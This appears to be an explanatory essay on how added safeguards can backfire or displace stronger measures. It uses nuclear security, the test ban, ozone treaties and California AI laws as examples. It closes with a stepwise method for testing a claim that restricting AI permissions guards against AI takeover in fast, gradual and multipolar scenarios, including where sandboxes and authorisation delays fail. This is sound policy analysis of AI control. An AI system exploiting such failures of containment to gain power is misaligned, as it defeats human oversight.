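Extra safeguards can increase risk. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) examined calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. Each new guard might be working for the thieves, guards may become careless because they rely on one another, and managers who feel safer may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of these three effects. The simulation shows that they can occur under certain assumptions,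 but it doesn't measure how often they do. Managers at an AI company might similarly feel safer after adding a monitoring system and give their agents access to more sensitive work.

Arms control provides evidence that a modest agreement can displace a stronger one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. This reduced radioactive fallout, which had caused much of the public pressure for a full ban. Testing continued underground, and a treaty banning all tests took another 33 years.

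Ozone protection is a good example of the opposite. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research and regular meetings, but didn't require them to reduce the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required large cuts in the main ones, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out. The protocol provided for regular scientific reviews, which gave governments a reason and an occasion to strengthen it.

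California's experience with AI is closer to the ozone case so far. SB 53 was weaker than the vetoed SB 1047, but it gave legislators a specific law to improve after the Hugging Face attack. The governor has since ordered work on stronger rules, which are not yet in force, though the attack may have mattered more than the law. These cases suggest that a modest measure is less likely to block a stronger one if it produces public evidence of its failures and includes a review date.

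### Testing a new claim of robustness

Luuk argues that restricting what AI systems can do and know is a better safeguard against AI takeover than limiting their intelligence, and that this applies "at any capability level". In one simulation of a digital setting, a highly intelligent agent progressed 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when 10 of the 100 possible discoveries needed slow authorisation.

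1. **State the criterion.** Luuk's figures compare the speed of two agents. They don't show whether the delay is long enough to prevent a catastrophe, so a supporter would have to set a standard, such as a delay of at least a year in every scenario.
2. **Name the scenarios.** Luuk tests the idea against a fast takeover. A supporter would also have to follow it through a gradual takeover, in which institutions choose to give AI more authority, and a multipolar scenario, in which rivals may grant permissions that one developer refuses.
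3. **Find the condition that makes the measure fail.** In a fast takeover, this could be a purely digital route to power, where Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker. In the other two scenarios, the measure fails if competition makes it too costly for people to keep refusing permission.
4. **Check whether other measures fail with it.** Competition could also lead companies to loosen their sandboxes, stop practising manual fallback and refuse to pause. None of these would then be a reliable backup. Air filters in public buildings would still work, but only against airborne disease.
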